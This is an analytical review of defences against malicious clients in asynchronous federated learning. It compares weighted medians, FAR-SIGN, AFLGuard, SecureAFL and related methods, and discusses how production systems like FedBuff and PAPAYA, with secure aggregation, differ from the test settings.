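Dahan and Levy combine the vectors by adapting existing rules to weighted inputs. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest value, until the sum exceeds half the total weight. The value it reaches is the median. In the three-worker run, the ordinary median of the latest gradients at second 9 was 4, which had the wrong sign. The weighted median is −1.5, A's latest gradient, because A had sent four of the six updates. For long vectors, the server can take a weighted median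 of each number separately, or use the weighted geometric median, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the vectors.

The weights help only if the workers that report most often are mostly honest. In the flooding example, the two attackers would hold 71% of the total weight and decide the result. An honest worker can also distort the result if it breaks down after sending 600 of the first 1,000 updates, because its last vector remains the weighted median until the other workers have sent another 200.

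Dahan and Levy measure how well a rule works by a number c. The rule's expected squared distance from the weighted honest average is at most c times the weighted average spread of the honest vectors. For both weighted medians,

c = (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))²,

where λ is the malicious share of the weight. This is 1.8 at λ = 0.2 and 9 at λ = 0.4. Even with no attackers it is 1, because a median does not average out noise as well as a mean does.

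A second step, called ω-CTMA, is meant to fix this. It sorts the vectors by their distance from the weighted median, then averages the nearest ones that together hold a share 1 − λ of the weight. When λ is small, the resulting c is proportional to λ, so it vanishes when the operator sets λ to zero. But the constant in the proof is large, with c equal to 60λ(1 + c₀), where c₀ is the median's c. At λ = 0.2 that is 33, compared with 1.8 for the median alone. The proven value is lower than the median's only when λ is below about 0.8%, so for larger shares the case for ω-CTMA depends on experiments.

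### Why the count is the right weight for honest workers

The weights fit a training method called μ²-SGD, which Dahan and Levy adapt to asynchronous workers. It uses two forms of averaging, one to limit staleness and the other to reduce noise.

The server sends workers an average of all the models so far, weighted toward the recent ones. At step t, a new model can move this average by at most 2/(t + 1) times D, the width of the region that training searches. Around step 1,000, ten steps move it by at most 2% of D, so a gradient that is ten versions old was computed on nearly the current average.

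The workers average their gradients, but they first correct the old ones for the model's movement. On receiving a new model, a worker draws a fresh sample and computes its gradient on both the new model and the one it received before. It then sends

d_new = g_new + (1 − 1/s)(d_old − g_old),

where d_old is the last vector it sent, g_new and g_old are the two gradients on the fresh sample, and s counts its updates.

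For example, on the loss x²/2, a worker's first estimate at x = 4 is 4.3, which is 0.3 too high. The worker then receives x = 1 and draws a sample whose gradients are 0.1 too low, so g_new = 0.9 at x = 1 and g_old = 3.9 at x = 4. It sends 0.9 + ½(4.3 − 3.9) = 1.1, which is close to the true gradient of 1. A plain average of 0.9 and 4.3 would give 2.6, which is much too high because it mixes gradients from two different points. The correction requires the worker to compute a second gradient for each report.

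After s updates, the expected squared error of an honest worker's vector is at most σ̃²/s, where σ̃² is a constant that depends on noise and delays. An honest worker with 400 updates thus has a quarter of the error bound of one with 100. Weighting each vector by its count gives the more accurate vectors more influence, and the weighted average of the honest vectors has an expected squared error of at most σ̃² divided by the total number of honest updates. With ordinary momentum, the error does not fall with the count in this way, so the weights are harder to justify.

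### What does "optimal" mean here?

For n workers and T updates, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected gap between the final loss and the lowest possible loss is at most of order

(G*D + LD²τ̄√(1 + c))/T + Dσ̃√(1 + cn)/√T.

Here G* is the length of the gradient at the best model, and τ̄ is the largest staleness among the workers, averaged over the run. Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows. Staleness appears only in the first term, which shrinks faster. Neither term depends explicitly on the number of model parameters, unlike earlier guarantees for asynchronous training with attackers.

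Dahan and Levy call this rate optimal. Without attackers and with c = 0, it matches the best known rate for ordinary asynchronous SGD. For training with attackers, they compare it with their own earlier guarantee for synchronous training, and the two agree when workers report in a fixed rotation. They do not prove that it is the best possible rate for asynchronous methods under attack. Protection also requires more updates. With ten workers and c = λ = 0.2, the factor 1 + cn is 3, so reaching a given accuracy takes about three times as many updates as without attackers. With the proven value of c, which is 33, it would take more than 300 times as many.

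The result requires a bounded search region, as well as the convex loss and identically distributed data mentioned earlier. The data condition rules out the slow workers with unusual data discussed above. If the method were used with them, their low counts would leave them with 2.4% of the votes, and ω-CTMA could discard these workers entirely.

The theorem also assumes that a worker's longest delay is at most K times its shortest, and K² multiplies part of σ̃². A phone that usually reports every minute but switches off overnight can make K several hundred. Attackers can also raise K, because the limit on the malicious share counts all updates since the start of training, which lets them stay silent at first and then send many updates in a row. If eight honest workers send the first 1,000 updates and λ = 0.4, the attackers may then send 666 in a row. The honest workers' delays rise from about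 8 versions to more than 670, which puts K at about 84 and K² at about 7,000. The theorem still holds, but its bound becomes much weaker. Each malicious update also makes the server take another step using the same old honest vectors.

Dahan and Levy tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In the main comparison, eight of 17 workers (47%) were malicious but sent only 30% or 40% of the updates. A worker's chance of reporting next was proportional to the square of its ID number, so some reported far more often than others. The weighted rules consistently gave higher accuracy than the unweighted ones under label flipping and sign flipping. This setup favors the weighted rules because the attackers' share of the updates was smaller than their share of the workers, and it would have favored the unweighted rules if the attackers had been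 few but fast.

Adding ω-CTMA improved accuracy in several attack scenarios, despite the large constant in its proof. In another test, with four of nine workers malicious, μ²-SGD did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both generally beat plain SGD. Using past gradients therefore helped, but μ²-SGD's correction brought no clear further gain.

### Giving every report the same step length

A server can also limit each report's influence by ignoring its size. *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAR-SIGN, which does this. The server sends a worker the model and a direction, and the worker returns one number, the slope of the loss in that direction. A worker that cannot compute gradients can estimate the slope from the loss at two nearby points.

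The server keeps a running average of the slopes for each worker and direction. When a report arrives, the server uses only the sign of that average to move the model a fixed distance downhill along the direction. It then adds the new slope to the average. Because the distance is fixed, an attacker that sends a slope of a million moves the model no further than one that sends 0.1.

The averaging matters because a noisy slope can have the wrong sign. If nine samples in ten give −1 and the tenth gives 19, the true slope is 1, but nine of the ten signs are wrong. FAR-SIGN shrinks the model's steps faster than the weight of new slopes in the averages, so the model changes slowly enough for the averages to follow the true slopes, even when reports are stale.

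Paul and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1 for smooth losses, even non-convex ones. Delays can be arbitrarily long, but long ones must be rare enough that the average squared delay is finite. The directions must also satisfy a robustness condition: for any gradient, the slopes for any f workers must add up to less, in absolute value, than those for the rest. If every worker covers every parameter, this means f < n/2.

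The algorithm as written assumes that each worker is equally likely to report next, and a flooding attacker would violate that assumption. Paul and colleagues say that the server can correct for unequal rates by dividing each step by the probability that its worker reports. In the flooding example, each of the attackers' reports would then count for a tenth as much, restoring the honest workers' eight-to-two majority. This is the opposite of dampening, since rare reports get longer steps. The correction requires the server to know each worker's identity and rate, and an attacker that suddenly reports faster would gain influence until the server adjusted.

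FAR-SIGN gives up several things in return:

- **Memory.** If every worker covers every parameter, the server stores one average per parameter for each worker. For a billion parameters, 50 workers and four bytes per number, that is 200 GB. Assigning each worker a single direction needs only one number per worker, but the robustness condition then requires at least as many workers as parameters, plus 2f.
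- **Speed in theory.** The average gradient shrinks nearly as fast as n^(−1/4), where n here counts updates. Paul and colleagues call this near-optimal, but the bound also contains the number of workers times the number of directions per worker to the power 3/2. For their own test network, this product is about 1.1 billion. If the remaining constant were 1, n would have to exceed 10³⁶ to offset it.
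- **Different data.** The theory assumes that all workers have the same loss. With eight workers favouring x = 0 and two favouring x = 1, the eight would win every vote between the two values, and the model would settle at 0 instead of 0.2.

Paul and colleagues tested FAR-SIGN on MNIST with 51 workers, 12 of them malicious. Without an attack, it reached 85% accuracy in 24 seconds, while the fastest buffered method took 417 seconds. Under four attacks, it took 35 to 120 seconds, and its best accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 89.0%. But the test had no delays, since each worker computed its slopes on the current model. FAR-SIGN saved time because it needed less computation and had no buffers to fill. For the same number of loss evaluations, the methods performed about equally well.

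The test also provides little evidence about the averaging. FAR-SIGN chose 64 of the network's 79,510 parameters at a time, and each run used 1.28 million loss evaluations. With a separate average for every worker and parameter, as the algorithm specifies, there were about four million averages. Most would have received at most one slope estimate, so the server would usually have acted on the sign of a single estimate. The step sizes also shrank by 1% every 100 iterations, which is too fast for the convergence theorem to apply.

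### Favouring updates that point the expected way

As Gao and colleagues describe AsyncDefender, a defence from 2025, the server weights each update by its cosine similarity with the global model, a measure of how closely the two directions agree. They object that an attacker can get a high weight by crafting a malicious update that points in the global model's direction.

An update whose cosine similarity to the favoured direction is 0.9 still has a component at right angles to it that is 44% of the update's length. In a model with many parameters, the attacker can use this component for a backdoor and repeat it in every update. A noisy honest gradient may have a cosine near zero, so weighting by cosine similarity can give the forged update far more weight than an honest one. Workers with unusual data face the same disadvantage.

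Gao and colleagues also tested AsyncDefender. On Fashion-MNIST, its error without an attack was 24%, twice that of unprotected training. Under their adaptive attack, its error was 43%, compared with 90% for unprotected training and 18% for their own method, SecureAFL. A backdoor with scaled-up updates worked 44% of the time against AsyncDefender and 7% against SecureAFL. The weights limited some attacks, but these results do not show whether imitating the favoured direction caused the remaining damage. A direct test would be to fix the malicious updates' cosine at several values and measure how the damage changed.

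## What do comparative tests show, and do they resemble systems in use?

The papers that introduced AFLGuard in 2022 and SecureAFL in 2026 each compare several defences under the same attacks. In both, Kardam and BASGD failed under the strongest attacks, while Zeno++ and AFLGuard, which rely on trusted data, usually performed better. But the papers rank Zeno++ and AFLGuard differently, and in each the researchers' own method performed best. The tests also differ from the asynchronous system Meta has described, which trains models on phones and hides every client's update from the server, so the server could not run most of the tested defences.

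### The 2022 comparison

Fang and colleagues compared AFLGuard with three other defences and an unprotected server on one synthetic and five real datasets. One client in five was malicious. Each update was between 0 and 10 versions old, with every value equally likely. On the real datasets, half of the server's 100 trusted examples came from a single class. The table shows the test error, in per cent, for two of the datasets.

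| Dataset and attack | No defence | Kardam | BASGD | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5 | 12 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| MNIST, Gaussian noise | 91 | 39 | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| MNIST, gradient × −10 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 9 | 7 |
| MNIST, adaptive attack | 91 | 91 | 90 | 10 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 26 | 29 | 47 | 41 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 88 | 63 | 81 | 52 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × −10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
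| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 90 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 36 |

Random guessing gives an error of about 90% on these datasets, so an unprotected server, Kardam and BASGD learned almost nothing under the reversed gradients and the adaptive attack. The errors of Zeno++ and AFLGuard stayed within three points of each other on MNIST, an easy dataset. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, but 15 points of it existed without any attack. The adaptive attack added 41 points to Zeno++'s error and 10 to AFLGuard's, even though Fang and colleagues designed it against AFLGuard.

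AFLGuard also stopped backdoors. The trigger worked on at most 4% of test inputs on any real dataset, compared with 47% to 100% on an unprotected server. Stale updates reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST. Under three of the attacks, the asynchronous version of AFLGuard had a 7% error, compared with 5% for a synchronous version.

BASGD's failure is harder to accept, because BASGD withstood the same reversed gradients in the MNIST tests by Cox and colleagues. The number of buffers could explain the difference. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, BASGD needs 41 buffers to ensure that most hold only honest updates. If clients report in random order, filling them takes at least 176 updates on average. The model would then change only about 11 times in a run of 2,000 updates, hardly enough to reach the 19% error that BASGD achieved without an attack. Either the server had fewer buffers than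 it needed, or the 2,000 iterations were model changes and not updates received.

The version of Kardam in this comparison may also differ from the original. Fang and colleagues describe it as accepting an update if its coefficient is below the median for all clients, but the original threshold would be the 80th percentile here. Their description also omits the frequency filter.

### The 2026 comparison

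Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL against seven other methods, including an unprotected server. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and Udacity (driving images used to predict the steering angle). Again, 20% of the clients were malicious and delays were spread evenly from 0 to 10. This time the 100 trusted examples were a random sample of all the clients' data. The ten attacks comprised five kinds of backdoor and five untargeted attacks, one of them designed against SecureAFL. The table gives errors in per cent, averaged over five runs.

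| Dataset and attack | No defence | Kardam | BASGD | Zeno++ | AFLGuard | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 12 | 17 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient × −1 | 41 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 34 | 13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian noise | 52 | 15 | 73 | 17 | 26 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max | 90 | 62 | 79 | 30 | 33 | 15 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | 90 | 90 | 90 | 33 | 35 | 18 |
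| CIFAR-10, no attack | 22 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × −1 | 48 | 33 | 42 | 33 | 37 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 80 | 45 | 81 | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Min-Max | 84 | 82 | 88 | 34 | 39 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 86 | 87 | 89 | 32 | 37 | 35 |

SecureAFL had the lowest error under every attack in the table except the adaptive one on CIFAR-10, where Zeno++'s error was three points lower. The standard deviations were up to three points, so a gap of that size may be due to chance. SecureAFL's advantage was clearest against backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with scaled-up updates worked 3% of the time under SecureAFL, 26% under AFLGuard and 54% under Zeno++.

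Trusted data alone did not guarantee good results. Sageflow, which also checks updates against trusted data, had an error of 90% under Gaussian noise on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 52% for the unprotected server. Under sign flipping on Udacity, the root mean squared error in the predicted angle was 0.29 for the unprotected server, 0.43 for AFLGuard and infinite for Zeno++. SecureAFL's error was 0.17, the same as without an attack.

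Sign flipping was milder in this study because Gao and colleagues multiplied gradients by −1, whereas Fang and colleagues had used −10. With two attackers among ten equally active clients, a factor of −1 only slows training on an unprotected server, but a factor of −10 reverses it, because the attackers' updates amount to twenty steps backward against the honest clients' eight forward.

Some of the other attacks were too weak to test the defences. Label flipping left the unprotected server's error on Fashion-MNIST at 12%, the same as without an attack, so a low error under this attack doesn't show that a defence works. Under the adaptive attack on Tiny-ImageNet, the unprotected server's error was 60%, one point lower than with no attack and two points lower than SecureAFL's. One number for CIFAR-100 is probably a misprint, because it would mean that a backdoor attack cut Zeno++'s error from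 48% to 21%.

### Why do the rankings change?

Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear in both studies, along with a backdoor attack that scales up its updates. Zeno++ and AFLGuard changed places on test error:

| Result, per cent | Zeno++, 2022 | AFLGuard, 2022 | Zeno++, 2026 | AFLGuard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST error, no attack | 26 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST error, adaptive attack | 29 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
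| Fashion-MNIST backdoor success | 5 | 4 | 24 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 error, no attack | 41 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 error, adaptive attack | 82 | 36 | 32 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 backdoor success | 6 | 1 | 54 | 26 |

Better trusted data explains only a small part of Zeno++'s lower error on CIFAR-10 in 2026, although it should have helped because Zeno++ tolerates skew badly. When Fang and colleagues removed the skew in 2022, Zeno++ still had an error of 77% under their adaptive attack, compared with 32% in 2026. A bigger reason may be that the two adaptive attacks have little in common, since the 2022 attack targets AFLGuard and the 2026 attack targets SecureAFL. The learning rates also differ, at 1/3200 in 2022 and 0.01 in 2026.

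AFLGuard's settings are another possible cause. Fang and colleagues tuned λ for their datasets, but Gao and colleagues do not give the value they used. Gao and colleagues also describe AFLGuard as accepting an update that points in broadly the same direction as the server's, which is Zeno++'s test. Minghong Fang worked on both papers, so this may be a loose summary. If the code matched the description, the 2026 experiments did not test AFLGuard.

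None of this explains the backdoor results. More representative trusted data should have made a backdoor harder to plant, yet its success rate rose severalfold under both defences. The studies used different triggers on CIFAR-10, and changing the trigger may be enough to make a seemingly successful defence fail.

The two studies also differ on how delay affects AFLGuard. Fang and colleagues raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50 on MNIST and saw almost no change in AFLGuard's error. Gao and colleagues made the same change on Fashion-MNIST and report that AFLGuard got notably worse. Both found Kardam sensitive to delay. In the 2022 tests, Kardam's error under Gaussian noise rose from 14% to 39% when the maximum delay went from 5 to 10.

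Gao and colleagues also made the clients' data differ more from one another, and the errors of Zeno++ and AFLGuard rose sharply even under simple attacks. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the trusted data and the clients' data. But the trusted examples were a random sample of all the clients' data, so they still represented the clients as a group. Each client now resembled the group less, and collecting better trusted data would not change that.

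### What could the attackers do?

In both papers, the designers of the defence also designed the hardest attack on it, and they have little reason to look for its weakest point. The adaptive attack by Fang and colleagues raised AFLGuard's error on Fashion-MNIST by 4 points. PoiSAFL, which Pang and colleagues designed to break defences, did more than four times as much damage to AFLGuard on the same dataset. The settings differ because PoiSAFL's clients can report in every round, but real attackers might be able to do that too.

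Attackers in the AFLGuard and SecureAFL tests could not flood the server, hold an update back or make sure that an update was fresh. The server in the SecureAFL tests picked clients and delays at random, and Gao and colleagues say that this follows the earlier tests of AFLGuard and Zeno++.

The attackers did have full knowledge of the system, but that knowledge helps much less without control over timing. For example, an attacker that knows AFLGuard's λ can send short reversed updates that pass the test, but these only slow training down when they make up 20% of the total. The flooding attackers described earlier could send enough of these updates to reverse the training.

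The adaptive attacks did not exploit asynchrony either. Fang and colleagues adapted a general attack on synchronous training by treating the server as if it averaged the updates it accepts. Gao and colleagues say only that their attacker knows about SecureAFL and tries to push the combined update as far as possible from its normal value. They do not mention manipulating the filter's list of past factors or exploiting clients that rarely report.

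### How do real delays differ?

Meta's researchers have measured delays in a working system. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021) introduced FedBuff in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. In FedBuff, the server adds up K updates before it changes the model. As soon as one client finishes, another starts, so the number training at any moment stays roughly constant. K = 10 worked well on all three datasets they tried.

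A half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a bell curve, best fitted the delays recorded while training on millions of real clients, 1,000 at a time, with K = 100. In this distribution, short delays are the most common, and longer ones become steadily rarer but have no maximum. About 11% of delays are more than twice the average, whereas none are in the uniform distribution used in the defence tests.

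The shape of the delay distribution can change the result of a comparison. On Sent140, a set of tweets, FedAsync needed 2.5 times as many updates as FedBuff to reach the target accuracy when delays were half-normal, but only 1.2 times as many when they were uniform. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the pattern reversed, and FedAsync needed 1.2 times as many updates with half-normal delays and 1.6 times as many with uniform ones. These runs had no attackers, so they don't show whether a filter's ranking would shift as much.

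The amount of staleness also depends on K. With 1,000 clients training at once, about 999 other updates arrive while one client computes, so the average update is about 10 versions old at K = 100 and about 100 versions old at K = 10. If the server stepped after every update, the average would be 999 versions. The average in the AFLGuard and SecureAFL tests was 5.

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in which Meta put FedBuff into production. Training times on clients' phones varied by a factor of more than 100, and the slow phones were very often the ones with many training examples. To test the effect of ignoring slow clients, Huba and colleagues looked at a synchronous version that starts more clients than it needs and discards the last to finish. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile,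 apparently those with the most data.

The defence tests assign delays without regard to the client, so late updates contain the same sort of data as prompt ones, and a filter that rejects late updates doesn't exclude any particular kind of data. On phones, such a filter would tend to exclude updates from the people who type the most. The tests cannot show this harm. An average test error could hide much of it, and neither comparison reports errors for slow clients separately.

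### What secure aggregation hides

Both comparisons cite FedBuff and PAPAYA as evidence that asynchronous federated learning is in real use. But the server in their tests can read each update and usually applies it individually, while PAPAYA's server combines updates under secure aggregation and can read only their sum.

Suppose three clients have updates of 1, 2 and −100. They add secret random numbers, or masks, of 7, −4 and 9, and send 8, −2 and −91. The server adds these up and gets −85. A separate component that knows the masks reveals only their total, 12. Subtracting 12 from −85 gives −97, the correct sum of the original updates.

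The average update is then about −32, although the median of the three is 1. The server cannot compute the median or identify the client that sent −100 because it never sees the three values. It also cannot run any other test that requires individual updates, including the filters of Kardam, SecureAFL, Zeno++ and AFLGuard, as well as Catalyst's grouping.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that secure aggregation is impossible when each update changes the model individually, because a server that holds the model from before and after the update can recover it as (x_t − x_{t+1})/η. Secure aggregation needs a buffer of at least two updates. Fully asynchronous servers, for which most of these filters were made, therefore cannot offer this form of privacy.

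Even with a buffer, ordinary secure aggregation can fail when updates arrive late. Pairs of clients often add masks to their updates that cancel in the sum, such as 5 and −5. These masks may not cancel when a buffer mixes updates from different rounds. If one client's update lands in this buffer and its partner's lands in the next, both sums are off by 5. So and Güler (2021) explain this problem in *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* and offer a protocol that solves it without special hardware.

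PAPAYA uses an enclave, the kind of shielded memory described earlier. Each client sends only its masked update to the server and only a 16-byte seed to the enclave, which can regenerate the mask from the seed. As a result, neither the server nor the enclave can inspect the unmasked update.

An enclave that received whole updates could run a filter itself. In a version of FedBuff with added privacy protection, the enclave already scales down any update whose norm exceeds a limit. But Huba and colleagues estimate that moving 1,000 updates of 20 MB each into an enclave would take about 6.5 seconds. They consider this unscalable, so their design sends the enclave only seeds.

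This design addresses a different threat. Nguyen and colleagues and Huba and colleagues both use secure aggregation to protect clients from an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but tries to learn about clients from what it receives. The defences in the comparisons assume that the server is trustworthy and that clients may be malicious. Secure aggregation hides individual clients' updates from the server, which removes the evidence these defences would use to protect the model.

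Some measures still work when updates are masked. A server can limit how often each client reports, because this requires only the client's identity. It can also give updates different weights if the enclave applies the same weights to the masks. BASGD might be adaptable too, since it compares only buffer averages. However, the server would have to wait for at least two updates in every buffer, and the method would expose several small sums to the server instead of one large one.

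Staleness weights again favor an attacker that replies quickly. FedBuff multiplies each update by 1/√(1+τ), which is gentler than the factors in the previous section. Still, at K = 10 with 1,000 clients training, a typical honest update is about 100 versions old and gets a tenth of its full weight, while an attacker that replies at once gets full weight. PAPAYA also weights each update by the number of examples the client trained on. The data never leave the phone, so the server cannot check that number. A client that claims 10,000 examples when it has 100 multiplies its influence by 100, unless the server caps the claim.

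### Clients that report only once

A second mismatch would remain even if the server could see everything, because Kardam, SecureAFL and the weights of Dahan and Levy all rely on repeated reports from the same client. In the SecureAFL tests on Fashion-MNIST, each of the 50 clients reported about 400 times. But on Sent140, FedBuff reached its target accuracy after 124,700 updates from a population of 660,120 clients, so at least four in five clients never reported.

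If no client has sent an earlier gradient, Kardam and SecureAFL have nothing to compare a new gradient with, and every count in Dahan and Levy's method is one or zero. Storing past updates would also be a problem. Huba and colleagues trained across nearly 100 million devices, and keeping one 20 MB update for each would take about 2,000 terabytes.

The share of clients that an attacker could realistically control also depends on how many clients there are. One malicious client in five is conceivable in the Udacity test, where the ten clients represent companies that develop self-driving cars. Among 100 million phones, the attacker would have to control 20 million to reach the same share.

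An attacker's 1,000 phones would make up 0.001% of that population but could send a larger share of the updates. PAPAYA uses phones only under certain conditions, such as when they are idle. If honest phones qualified 1% of the time and the attacker's phones always claimed to qualify, they would send about 0.1% of the updates. Fake clients could raise this share further if the server did not check that each client was a real device.

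A server with trusted data could test the sum of each buffer and discard the whole buffer if it would raise the loss. This check is more practical when attackers are rare. With K = 10 and 20% malicious updates, only 11% of buffers contain no malicious update, so the check would discard most honest updates or let most attacks through. At 0.1%, 99% of buffers contain none. Neither comparison tests this kind of check, or any attack at such a low rate.

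Even a rare attacker can do harm, because a single update of unlimited length can determine the whole sum. A cap on length would help a great deal. If no update may be longer than G and each average includes K = 10 updates, replacing an honest update with a malicious one moves the average by at most G/5. But clients cannot be relied on to enforce the cap, and an enclave that receives only seeds cannot measure an update's length. Without further cryptography, an operator would have to send full updates into the enclave, which is slower.

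*Green Federated Learning*, a 2023 study of energy use, shows that the design remained in use after the first papers on it. The study describes a company's production system that builds on PAPAYA and uses FedBuff for asynchronous training. The server picks a new device as soon as another reports that it has finished. Choosing which device trains next gives the server a way to limit flooding, which the simulated servers in the comparisons never needed.
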